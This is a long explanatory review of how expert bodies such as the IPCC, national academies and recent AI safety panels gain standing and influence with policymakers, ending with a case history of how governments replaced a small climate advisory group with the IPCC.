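# How scientific convenings gain credibility and reach with policymakers over time

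## What scientific convenings are and how their standing is judged

A scientific convening is a body or meeting that gathers experts to form and publish a collective view. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988, is one example. Others are an expert committee of a national academy and a one-off weekend meeting of physicists who sign a statement. The experts seldom do new research for a convening. They read the existing work, argue about what it supports and write down what they can agree on, hoping that ministers, legislators and civil servants will take notice.

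A scientific convening cannot pass a law or spend a ministry's budget, and officials are free to ignore its advice, so its influence depends on whether people in government think it worth hearing. Scholars have studied how expert bodies gain that standing mainly in environmental and health policy, where the record covers several decades. The record in artificial intelligence is short because the main convenings on AI safety date from 2023 or later.

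### Types of convening

Convenings are easiest to sort by who calls them together.

In a government-commissioned assessment, governments ask experts to systematically review the scientific evidence on a question that officials face. The IPCC works this way. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned its nearest counterpart in AI, the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each named a representative to its advisory panel.

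A standing academy or advisory body continues from one question to the next. Examples are the US National Academy of Sciences and, in AI, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The Panel also writes an annual assessment, so it fits two types. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel contrasts it with the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that gave policy advice in 2023 and 2024 and then disbanded.

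Scientists can also meet without a government asking them to. Such a meeting is an unofficial dialogue when the participants come from rival states and have ties to their governments but speak only for themselves. An example in AI is the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), where prominent researchers from China, Canada and elsewhere work on reducing the technology's risks. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed the statements from the Beijing and Venice meetings.

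At a state summit, governments are the participants and scientists supply evidence for their talks. Summits in South Korea, France and India followed the one at Bletchley. When the UK government announced the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, it said the report was meant to inform the Korean and French meetings. The second edition came out in February 2026, in time for India's AI Impact Summit, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

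The last type is the research conference, where researchers mostly address one another. The Singapore Conference on AI is one, though it also produces documents for officials. Its 2025 outcome document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out technical research areas that participants agreed on, as a basis for talks among policymakers, scientists and industry. The Singapore AI Safety Institute issued a successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in July 2026.

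### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The terms usually used to describe the standing of expert advice come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). Cash and colleagues argued that officials look for salience and legitimacy as well as scientific quality. Scientists had long assumed that sound research would carry weight by its quality if it was peer-reviewed and kept clear of politics.

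Information is credible when its audience judges it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few officials can check this for themselves. A water manager cannot audit an aquifer model, but she can see that respected hydrologists built it, that other hydrologists reviewed it, and that the agency behind it has been right before. Cash and colleagues call this judging "by proxy". Open disagreement among experts damages credibility, so opponents of a conclusion advertise it. This is one reason convenings work so hard for consensus.

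Information is salient if it bears on a choice its audience faces at the time. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will start, so even an accurate forecast of the season's total rainfall is not salient to him. The Global Biodiversity Assessment also lacked salience. Its intended readers, the states party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen and largely ignored the answers.

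Legitimacy is whether an audience judges the process unbiased, fair and respectful of its views and interests. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few scientists and perspectives from those countries. Such an objection can be valid even if nobody disputes the findings.

All three are judgments made by particular people, so an assessment can be credible to one group and not to another. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with the High Plains Aquifer, which supplies the farms of the US Great Plains. State officials may well trust an assessment by the state geological survey, since the survey employs the state's best geologists and submits its work to peer review. Landowners above the aquifer may distrust the same assessment because its writers do not know local conditions.

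These judgments also change over time. People are more likely to find a source credible or fair when others already do, which favours established bodies. Users can also check whether the scientists were right in the past, and an older body may have more standing to lose than a new one if they were not.

Cash and colleagues also claim that advice must meet a minimum on all three attributes at once, with each important audience, and that strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Efforts to raise one can also lower another. If officials help to set the questions, the answers become more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has distorted the science. The evidence comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, farm research and fisheries. However, nobody has located the minimums. Cash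 and colleagues say only that they exist and that they vary by issue and over time, so it is easy to explain any ignored report afterwards by saying it fell short on one of the attributes. The three attributes have still been adopted elsewhere as a checklist. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, applies them to health advice under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

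### Reach

Unlike a convening's standing, which is a matter of opinion, its reach, or how far it gets with officials, depends on what those officials do. Reach can be divided into four steps.

| Step | What happens | What would count as a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials know of the convening and its findings | Officials can describe the findings when asked; ministries circulate the text |
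| Access | Members or their text get in front of the people who decide | An invitation to brief a minister or testify; a place on an intergovernmental agenda |
| Use in a decision | Officials draw on the findings while they weigh a choice | A citation in an impact assessment or a negotiating draft; officials' own accounts of the decision |
| Adoption | The decision contains what the convening found or proposed | A clause, standard or budget line that matches the text and was absent from earlier plans |

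The idea of steps goes back to a "ladder" of research use that Knott and Wildavsky proposed in 1980. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) used a version of it to survey social scientists at Canadian universities. They asked whether, over the previous five years, each scholar had passed research on to practitioners, and whether practitioners had read and understood it, cited it, tried to adopt it, let it influence a choice, and applied it. Of the 1,229 scholars who gave usable answers, 361 (29%) never reached the first rung, because they had not regularly passed their results to anyone outside the university. The next large drop was at citation, which 170 of the remaining 800 did not reach. The top rung was reached by 412 (33%), but that figure is probably too high, because the scholars were reporting on their own influence and an answer of "sometimes"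 was enough to clear a rung.

Convenings often reach the rungs out of order, although Landry and colleagues treat each rung as building on the one below. The General Assembly resolution that created the UN's AI panel in August 2025 also gave it a place on the agenda of a new intergovernmental meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel therefore had access to policymakers about six months before its members were appointed. According to the United Nations, it issued a preliminary report ahead of the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. An unofficial group may instead get wide press coverage without any access to policymakers. Adoption is the hardest step to establish, because a government that does what a panel recommends may have intended to do so anyway.

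### How officials use research

A citation in a government document does not show how officials used the research. The standard classification of these uses began with Carol Weiss of Harvard University, who studied how American officials used social science, and later scholars expanded it. Officials may use research to make a decision (instrumental use), to think differently about a problem (conceptual use), or to justify a choice they have already made (symbolic use).

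Most experts hope for instrumental use, but Weiss thought it was rare. Her 1979 paper, as summarized in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions that must all be met. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, reach those people while they are still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. When all these conditions are met, she observed, the decision is usually a small one.

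Conceptual use is slower and, in Weiss's view, more important. She called it "enlightenment", a process in which ideas from research gradually enter the way informed people talk about a subject, until officials who have never opened the original study take them for granted. *Evaluation for Decisions*, her 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, traced how such ideas reach government through officials' staff, the press, interest groups, networks of specialists and expert commissions. Politicians find commissions especially attractive because the members come from different camps and have already fought out their differences, so an official can embrace the report without much fear of opposition. But Weiss had warned in her 1979 paper that nothing filters the ideas that spread through enlightenment, so wrong generalizations spread along with sound ones.

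Research is used symbolically when a minister chooses a policy and then looks for a study to defend it. *Knowledge in process* (De Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010) also counts it as symbolic use when an official cites ongoing research as a reason not to act yet. Setting up an expert panel can be an effective way to delay action.

These uses often overlap in practice. In 1987 Weiss sorted them differently, into warning, guidance, rethinking a problem and rallying support, but acknowledged that these also overlap, since a study that raises an alarm may also suggest a remedy and win votes for it. Most surveys find that conceptual use is the most common. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* found this among the public health agencies it covered, but it also found that instrumental use was more common than symbolic use, contrary to earlier results.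 The low figure for symbolic use may be an underestimate. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring research impact, points out that officials may not admit that they use research as cover, or may not notice that they do.

De Goede and colleagues tried to match the kinds of use to the rungs of the ladder. Instrumental use overlaps with the top rungs and conceptual use with the middle one, but symbolic use has no obvious rung. Someone counting citations cannot tell a government that quotes a panel's report to defend a settled policy from one that learned something from it. To tell them apart, a historian has to find out when the government decided on the policy.

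### Independence

Independence is freedom from outside control. Outsiders can control the funding, the membership, the questions considered or the text produced, so a convening may be independent in some respects but not others.

Funding includes staff and office support. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the first International AI Safety Report, and it provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) page. Funders don't necessarily interfere with the work, but they can withdraw their support.

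Membership here means the power to choose the experts. More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's AI panel. The Secretary-General picked 40 of them, giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The General Assembly then appointed them, with no more than two members of any one nationality.

The power to set the questions is easier to overlook because it is used before anyone starts writing. The same panel, for example, may examine AI's opportunities, risks and impacts only outside the military domain, and it is not allowed to prescribe policy.

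Outsiders first notice who controls the text. Governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, the short version meant for officials, line by line. Bengio and colleagues write that the experts behind the International AI Safety Report had full discretion over its content, and the United Nations describes its panel's findings as exempt from UN review or approval. While states were still negotiating the UN panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested an intermediate arrangement in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

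That proposal points to a difficulty in linking independence to standing. Outsiders can often tell from a body's charter and accounts who controls it, but how they judge that control depends on who they are. A government that has placed its own nominee on a panel may consider the process fairer as a result, while a scientist in another country may see the same appointment as interference.

### The kinds of evidence

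The evidence on how convenings gain standing and reach takes several forms and is easiest to follow from the general to the recent. Theory comes first because it identifies the trade-offs to look for. Case histories of the IPCC, national academies and unofficial scientists' meetings then trace how bodies gained and lost influence over decades, although a single history can rarely separate what a body did well from lucky timing. Comparative studies examine many bodies to see whether a pattern found in one holds in others. Experiments, surveys and citation counts provide firmer numbers on narrower questions, such as which kind of summary an official prefers. AI venues come last and are so recent that attention and access are much easier to document than adoption, but the older cases give some idea of how long adoption can take.

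## The theory of organizations between science and government

Scientists traditionally held that advice should be kept separate from politics, and assumed that this was possible. From the 1980s onwards, scholars who studied scientists and officials at work came to doubt that it was. Their doubts led to a theory about which kinds of organization can give advice that both scientists and officials accept.

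### Drawing the line and blurring it

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to set science apart from other activities. He studied how they had distinguished it from religion and from rivals they dismissed as pseudoscience, and how they had defended it against restrictions in the name of national security. He found that scientists attributed different and sometimes inconsistent qualities to science instead of relying on a fixed definition. They used the distinction to claim authority over a subject, shut out competitors or resist outside control.

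Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and policy, applied Gieryn's idea to American regulation. Regulators often have to act on thin evidence, and arguing about whether a question is "scientific" then also means arguing about who gets to answer it. In a 1987 paper, for instance, she noted that companies often wanted scientists to peer-review proposed regulations because this would shift power away from the regulatory agency.

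Her 1990 book, *The Fifth Branch*, examined the committees of scientists that advise US agencies. She found that advice could be more productive when scientists and officials did not keep their roles strictly separate. When the stakes are high, she argued, no committee, however eminent, has enough authority to end a dispute on scientific grounds alone. Successful committees negotiated what would count as adequate evidence, then used their scientific standing to defend the result. Their members had to understand the agency's problem as well as their own discipline. In a passage quoted in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, she calls this work "a hybrid activity" because it mixes scientific reasoning with a good deal of social and political judgment.

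A blurred line between science and government is hard to maintain, though, because officials may start to dictate findings or scientists may present their political preferences as results. David Guston, a political scientist then at Rutgers University, tried to explain how some organizations avoid both problems.

### Boundary organizations

Guston proposed that scientists and politicians can safely negotiate the boundary between science and politics inside an organization that answers to both. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) set out three criteria for such a "boundary organization" in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*.

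An organization between science and government must give people the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create boundary objects, which each side can use for its own purposes without sharing the other's aims. For example, a scientist can use a patent to prove that she made a discovery first, and a politician can count it as a sign that public research money is well spent. A scientific assessment can work the same way.

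People from both sides must also take part, usually with professional mediators between them. Much of the mediators' work is translation, such as turning an official's worry into a question a researcher can investigate, or explaining to officials what a probability means.

Finally, the organization must have a separate line of accountability to each side. The Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry set up with equal funding, was one of the candidates Guston's workshop discussed.

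The reasoning behind this last criterion comes from principal-agent theory, an economic account of delegation that Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, applied to science. A principal has money or other resources but lacks the skill to do a job, so it engages an agent who has the skill. The agent knows more about its own abilities and effort than the principal does, and this causes two problems:

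- Hidden information, or adverse selection: the principal cannot tell which candidates are best suited to the job. A minister who needs a panel on an unfamiliar subject may choose well-connected scientists over better ones.
- Hidden behaviour, or moral hazard: the principal cannot tell whether the agent is doing its best. A panel may spend its time on questions that interest its members and have little to do with what the minister asked.

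Principals try to limit both problems with incentives and monitoring. But principals can also cheat, for example by commissioning a report and then withholding some of the promised money.

Braun and Guston describe a 1998 model by Barend van der Meulen that treats the relationship between government and scientists as a game. The government can trust the scientists or monitor them, and the scientists can comply with its wishes or pursue their own interests. If the government trusts them, they do better by pursuing their own interests, which gives the government reason to monitor. Monitoring gives the scientists reason to comply, but once they comply, it is a waste of money, so the government goes back to trusting them. In a single round, at least one side always wants to change its choice. Cooperation becomes possible when the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, which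 is a reason to expect more from a standing body than from a one-off meeting.

A boundary organization is an agent with two principals, politicians and scientists. Politicians can check that the research serves public goals, and scientists can check that politicians are not dictating the results. If the organization gives in to one side, it risks losing the other's support. Guston and colleagues illustrate this with the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the US Congress. Both Democrats and Republicans sat on its governing board, so a partisan report would have angered half of its overseers, and neutrality was its safest strategy. The example is imperfect because both principals were groups of politicians, and because neutrality did not save the office from a new Republican majority, which abolished it in 1995. Guston and colleagues attribute the closure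 mainly to budget-cutting.

Having two principals does not guarantee balance either. Braun and Guston note that having several principals is an advantage for the agent. A clever secretariat could use it to tell each side what it wants to hear. They also report that research councils, which distribute government money to scientists, seemed to serve mainly scientists' interests after the Second World War and have more recently shifted towards politicians' interests. Guston and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much blurring is productive and how much is destructive. Their workshop looked for plausible examples of boundary organizations and did not set out to test whether such organizations work better than other bodies.

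### A simulation of experts who talk across fields

Boissin (2009), in *Boundary Organizations*, observed that people accepted the benefits of boundary organizations based on examples, without formal proof. He built a computer simulation of 200 experts, half scientists and half economists. Each expert holds opinions on two scales, one for each field, and has a level of credibility and uncertainty. The experts meet in pairs and may change each other's minds if their opinions are close enough. More credible experts have more influence. Uncertainty shrinks with every exchange, so opinions eventually settle.

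Ordinary experts in the simulation can discuss only their own field. Boissin let some of them act as go-betweens who could talk across fields, raised their share in steps from zero to half, and ran the simulation ten times at each step. A few go-betweens made a large difference. When they were 5% of the experts, the number of separate opinions held by more than 1% of the experts fell by 11%. It fell by 22% when they were 10% and by 32% when they were 30%, after which adding more had no further effect. Opinion also became more concentrated, as the number of opinions needed to account for half of the experts fell from seven without go-betweens to four with 5%. Go-betweens did not make the experts settle their views any faster.

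This supports only part of Guston's theory. The simulation includes no officials and no one the experts answer to, so it cannot show whether accountability to two sides keeps an organization stable. It also has no correct or incorrect opinions. The experts influence one another without new evidence, and Boissin assumes that fewer, larger camps are better for a decision-maker. That would be false if one of the small camps that disappeared had been right.

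### Thresholds, tensions and complementarities

Guston was concerned with how an organization is built, while Cash and colleagues, two of whom had taken part in his workshop, looked at what audiences think of its advice. Invented scores out of ten show how their rule of a minimum, or threshold, on every attribute differs from judging a venue by its average:

| Venue (invented scores) | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy | Average | At least 4 on everything? |
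|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6.3 | No |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | Yes |

Venue A might be a group of eminent scientists from two or three rich countries who write about an urgent problem. Its average is higher than Venue B's, but governments elsewhere can reject its report as unfair. Nobody has a strong reason to ignore Venue B, though it is less impressive.

The calculation becomes harder with more than one audience. Suppose that venue B starts with a score of 6 on everything from both scientists and ministries, and then lets governments sign off on its text before publication. The scores, again invented, might change like this:

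| Audience | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 6 → 3 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 5 |
| Ministries | 6 → 6 | 6 → 8 | 6 → 8 |

Ministries consider the text more relevant because their officials steered it towards the choices they face, and fairer because they had a say in it. Scientists suspect that the officials weakened the findings. The average across both audiences is still 6, but the venue's credibility among scientists is now below the threshold. Respected scientists may stop volunteering, and because officials judge a report partly by who wrote it, the venue may later lose credibility with ministries too.

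Cash and colleagues report a similar split in fisheries. The more closely scientists work with the managers who regulate fishing, the more likely those managers are to trust the scientists' estimates of fish stocks, but others may trust the estimates less if they think the managers are politicized. In Newfoundland and Nova Scotia in the late 1980s and early 1990s, inshore fishermen sharply criticized a scientific advisory committee that had close ties to Canada's fisheries department.

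Whether a venue remains credible enough after giving governments sign-off depends on how credible it was at the start. If scientists had given venue B an 8 for credibility, the same loss of three points would have left it at 5, safely above the threshold. This suggests building a scientific reputation first and giving governments more control later. The reverse order is also possible, since Cash and colleagues think different attributes matter most at different times. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first brought together regional groups of stakeholders to help set its agenda, which served salience and legitimacy, and left the more selective expert analysis for later.

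Some measures can raise all three attributes at once. Cash and colleagues give the example of adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment that richer countries dominate. These scientists may supply missing knowledge, which makes the findings more credible, and raise questions that matter to more governments. More countries also come to see the assessment as partly their own. In their case studies of water management and Pacific El Niño forecasts, Cash and colleagues found similar benefits from involving local users.

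Not everyone agrees that weakness on one attribute is so damaging. In *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics*, Haas (2018) collected thirteen criteria by which states might judge a scientific panel and argued that meeting more of them is better than meeting fewer. He thinks panels can survive political attacks on their accuracy and reputation partly because they have many other sources of standing. He also points out that people may overlook a flawed process if they believe an institution, such as a central bank, gets good results. If he is right, strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, and venue A might do well after all.

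### The case for autonomy

In 2011, Peter Haas and Casey Stevens proposed a rival to Guston's theory, in which the more autonomous science is from politics, the more it influences policy. According to Littoz-Monnet's *Production and uses of expertise by international bureaucracies*, they analysed more than 30 international environmental regimes (the agreements and institutions through which states manage a shared problem) to find out when scientific bodies influence policy.

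Haas suggests that autonomy might matter because states defer to experts they consider competent and impartial, and he measures impartiality by independence from state sponsors. If so, a panel that answers to governments may lose the reputation that made governments listen to it. But he acknowledges that states also want to keep control over their own policies, and that they convene and fund most international panels. A government may therefore trust an independent panel more but still be reluctant to create one.

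*Epistemic Institutions and Epistemic Cooperation in International Environmental Governance* rejects the conventional view that autonomy is beneficial for scientific institutions. It compares treaty bodies to companies, which can buy a component from an independent supplier or make it themselves. A treaty body can likewise get advice from an independent scientific institution or a subordinate one. According to principal-agent theory, one reason to prefer a subordinate institution is that a government can supervise its own advisers more closely.

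Evidence from climate negotiations also suggests that keeping a distance from politics has drawbacks. Rietig (2014), in *'Neutral' experts?*, studied when government representatives at the UN climate talks of 2009 to 2011 found expert input useful. Deep knowledge mattered, as did long involvement in the subject, personal networks and a willingness to approach officials directly. An expert who keeps away from politics will find most of these hard to acquire. However, officials can find input useful without changing their position because of it, so this is weaker evidence about influence on decisions.

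Critics have also questioned how autonomous experts can be. Haas's argument builds on his earlier work on "epistemic communities", networks of professionals whose recognized expertise gives them a say in policy. According to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, criticism of that work was important because it drew attention to power and who holds it. Even scientists free of government control depend on universities and funders, and share the assumptions of their societies.

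The two theories conflict less if contact with officials is limited to certain stages. Cash and colleagues recommend a "selectively permeable" boundary, where mediators pass on users' questions to the researchers but keep politics out of the research. A convening could then let governments influence its questions while its experts keep control of the text. The theories are fairly consistent on this arrangement but conflict over bodies such as the IPCC, where governments also approve part of the text.

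### Objections to the framework

Clark Miller, another participant in Guston's workshop, argued in 2001 that the theory fits international bodies poorly. Within one country, scientists and officials in a given field usually have settled habits about whose expertise counts and how to use it. Countries differ in these habits, and new international institutions keep appearing and changing the relations among the old ones. Many of these institutions also mix science and politics, so an organization has no single line between the two to straddle. Miller's map of the institutions that do this kind of work on climate change, drawn from an American perspective, included 11.

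Guston's two-principal model is also less clear at this level. "Government" may mean almost two hundred states with different interests, and each may want its own nationals on a panel, even when the leading experts on a question come from a few countries.

The three attributes are also hard to measure, because they are not mutually exclusive, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge, and other scholars use the same words differently. According to *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology, William Clark and Giandomenico Majone had already proposed in 1985 that advice must be technically credible, relevant to policy and politically legitimate. The article bases legitimacy on an independent search for truth, free from manipulation by interested parties, while Cash and colleagues base it on whether an audience feels fairly treated. Government sign-off could therefore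 lower legitimacy in the first sense and raise it in the second, so two researchers could score the same reform in opposite directions.

Haas uses "legitimacy" even more broadly, to cover reputation, impartiality, consensus, openness and results. He concedes that some of his categories are "a bit arbitrary", since fairness can describe either a process or its outcome. He also found very little empirical work on how states or other audiences apply such criteria to science. Researchers can easily explain a failure afterwards, so a fair test needs evidence of what each audience thought before the outcome was known.

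### Predictions to test

Bodies that are strong in some qualities and weak in others are the best test of whether thresholds exist. If governments widely considered a panel unfair but still relied on it, that would be evidence against Cash and colleagues' view and for Haas's.

The theories also make different predictions about control. If influence depends on autonomy, it should fall as governments gain power over a body's membership and text. If Guston is right, bodies that answer to both scientists and officials should last longer than those that answer to only one group. A body that answers only to scientists should lose officials' interest, and one that answers only to officials should lose scientists' respect. In the worked example, government sign-off should also help a body with ministries but hurt it with scientists, and bodies with a strong scientific reputation should withstand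 it best.

Time should matter as well, because users can check a body's past findings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official thinks a new panel is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its findings holding up, or mediocre, with 60% holding up. Each finding that holds up multiplies the odds that the panel is good by 1.5 (90 divided by 60), so after three of them she is about 77% confident that it is good. If the next finding is wrong, the odds fall by a factor of four, because a mediocre panel makes errors four times as often. Her confidence drops to 46%, slightly below the initial 50%.

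On this reasoning, a body's credibility should grow with the number of its findings that people can check, and its age alone should add little. People can check a seasonal forecaster's work every year, but they may have to wait a long time to check the first findings of a panel that assesses risks several decades away. These effects will be weaker where officials follow other people's opinion of a body without looking at its record.

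A good record in one subject should also be of little help in another. Haas observes that scientific reputation is highly specific to an issue, citing Linus Pauling, whose campaign to promote the benefits of vitamin C failed despite his eminence in chemistry.

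## Case history: why governments replaced a small climate expert group with the IPCC

In the late 1980s, two international bodies gave expert advice on climate change. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases consisted of a handful of scientists picked by three international organizations, while the IPCC's members are governments. Both drew on much the same science, and the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin belonged to the first and chaired the second. The advisory group last met in 1990, while the IPCC became the main scientific adviser to climate negotiators. Comparing them therefore tests whether advisers gain influence by keeping their distance from governments, as Haas and Stevens proposed, or by answering to both governments and scientists, as Guston proposed.

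### The Villach conference of 1985

Both bodies grew out of a series of workshops in Villach, Austria. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the non-governmental International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) sponsored the workshops. At the 1980 workshop, scientists thought it was too early to plan how to manage carbon dioxide.

In October 1985 the sponsors brought together 89 scientists from 29 countries and their own staffs. They attended as individuals, and the conference chairman, James Bruce, recalled that the organizers had asked them to set aside their national policy perspectives. The scientists concluded that greenhouse gases could reach the equivalent of a doubling of pre-industrial carbon dioxide as early as 2030. A doubling would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C and raise the sea by 20 to 140 centimetres.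 They urged governments to take this into account in their energy and emissions policies. They also asked the sponsors to set up a small task force and, if necessary, to start considering a global convention.

Several participants later credited Villach with a new scientific consensus. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) checked this against earlier assessments and found little new science. A US National Academy of Sciences report had given the same range of warming in 1979. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council had already stressed the importance of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which was the most discussed finding at Villach. But the scientists had changed their view of what governments should do. The 1983 report had recommended more research, and Thomas Malone, who had taken part in the study, had told Congress in 1984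 that the situation called for "caution not panic". At Villach he said he had changed his mind and that it was time to start work on a convention.

Franz attributes the change partly to the scientists being free from domestic politics. The committee that wrote the 1983 report had worked under an act of Congress, with the Department of Energy managing the research, whereas nobody at Villach had to answer to a national agency. But the same three sponsors had convened the cautious meeting of 1980, so independence cannot be the whole explanation. By 1985, because of the other gases, scientists expected serious warming decades sooner than before, within the participants' own lifetimes or their children's. Governments had also just signed a convention to protect the ozone layer, which made a climate agreement look possible.

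The conclusions reached officials mostly through personal contacts. The press ignored them, according to Spencer Weart's history of climate science for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and Franz found that the organizers did little to publicize them. But one participant, Gordon Goodman, also advised the World Commission on Environment and Development, which the UN had set up under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Observers credit him with drafting the climate passages of the commission's widely read 1987 report, and those passages relied almost entirely on the Villach conclusions.

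### Six experts without a budget

The sponsors created the task force in July 1986 as the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) lists six members, two from each sponsor, including Bolin and Goodman. A passage that Weart quotes refers to seven members.

Agrawala blames the group's weakness on hasty design. Nobody had specified which issues it should cover. It did not have to report to governments or even to the governing bodies of its three sponsors. One observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of those organizations. Policymakers therefore had little idea of what the group was doing and no say in its priorities. It also had no budget. Bolin told Agrawala that he had been "very ambivalent" about a group with "no money and no muscle".

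Goodman eventually obtained money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a private foundation, for two workshops in the autumn of 1987. He planned them with Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, and George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center. About fifty scientists and technical experts met in Villach to examine the effects of warming on different regions. A smaller group, including officials from several governments, then met in Bellagio, Italy, to discuss policy.

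The participants proposed limiting global warming to 0.1 °C per decade, based mainly on estimates of how fast tree species can migrate as the climate changes. They calculated that staying within this limit could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66%. They also suggested a maximum rate of sea-level rise of between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade.

These limits gave officials something definite to aim for, but their authority was doubtful. The workshops took place under the advisory group's name, although Agrawala reports that many of its busy members had little influence over them. He also argues that the science could not support one threshold for so many different natural and social systems, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgment that scientists are not specially qualified to make. The group was free from government control, but it was not clearly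 independent because it had to find other patrons. Weart adds that its dependence on private foundations and its links with outspoken environmentalists made people suspect it of partisanship.

### Why the United States wanted an intergovernmental body

Pressure for a different kind of body came mainly from the United States, the largest emitter of greenhouse gases and the largest financial contributor to the UN. After Villach, UNEP director Mostafa Tolba wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz to urge action on climate change. Tolba had just helped negotiate the ozone convention and wanted another for the climate. A board of officials from several US agencies discussed his letter during 1986 but could not agree on an answer.

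The Department of Energy opposed using the Villach report to justify a convention. According to Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, the department said it objected because government officials had not prepared the report. Their account is not neutral, because both worked at the Environmental Protection Agency, which took the other side. Agrawala suspects that rivalry also played a part. The department had been running its own climate assessment, had competed with the Villach organizers for some of the same scientists, and had tried with little success to promote its work at the 1985 conference.

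The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and did not want to pay for action based on it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a convention but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first.

The agencies agreed on an intergovernmental assessment, but for different reasons. The Department of Energy would get official experts, and the White House could postpone decisions while the experts worked. Supporters of a convention could expect governments that had taken part in the assessment to be more ready to negotiate.

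Governments were drawn to the IPCC partly because it gave them more control. Allan (2014) describes it as a way to "reassert governmental control" over a process that UNEP and activist scientists had been driving. In Weart's account, conservatives in the Reagan administration disliked the idea of a prestigious new climate body but were more afraid of what independent scientists might say without one. Skodvin notes in *Origin and Design* that the United States later chaired the IPCC's working group on policy responses and reportedly used that position to argue that further action was not urgent. American officials also wanted to keep Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had the ozone talks, so they proposed that WMO and UNEP sponsor the new body jointly. ICSU dropped out, perhaps because it was non-governmental and more interested in research than in policy.

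Other governments had their own reasons to want a larger body. When the climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked Bolin whether another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part. Agrawala calls the small group's credentials "impeccable", but the group had a problem with what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy.

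The two designs differed in almost every respect:

| | Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six experts | Governments, which nominate experts |
| Sponsors | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | WMO and UNEP |
| Task | Not clearly defined | Assess the science, the impacts and possible responses |
| Accountable to | Nobody, formally | Member governments, meeting in plenary |
| Policy advice | Workshops under its name proposed limits on warming | Avoids recommendations; governments approve the summaries line by line |

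### The order of events

Oppenheimer, who took part in the 1987 workshops, described a chain of influence. In his account, the Bellagio report was a basis for the recommendations of a large conference in Toronto in June 1988, which in turn gave impetus to the creation of the IPCC. If so, independent scientists had pushed governments into acting. Agrawala's dates contradict this:

| Date | Event |
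|---|---|
| October 1985 | Villach conference |
| July 1986 | Sponsors set up the advisory group |
| 1986 | US agencies discuss Tolba's letter and settle on an intergovernmental assessment |
| June 1987 | WMO's Executive Council asks for an "intergovernmental mechanism" |
| September to November 1987 | Workshops in Villach and Bellagio |
| March 1988 | WMO invites governments to join the proposed panel |
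| June 1988 | Toronto conference, during a heat wave in the United States |
| November 1988 | First session of the IPCC |

The Executive Council's request came a few months before the workshops and a year before Toronto, so neither event can have caused the decision to involve governments. American officials were unhappy with the advisory group before anyone proposed the limits on warming, so they must have objected to how the group was set up or to what they expected it to do.

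Weart traces the planning of the Toronto conference to the Bellagio workshop, but Franz found that Canada's environment minister had offered to host such a conference in May 1986, well over a year before the workshop. The organizers later arranged to use the workshops' results, which reached the conference in a background paper. The conference called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, far below the 66% that the workshops had calculated. Participants disagree about whether the 20% figure came from the conference's energy experts, from environmental groups or from a political compromise.

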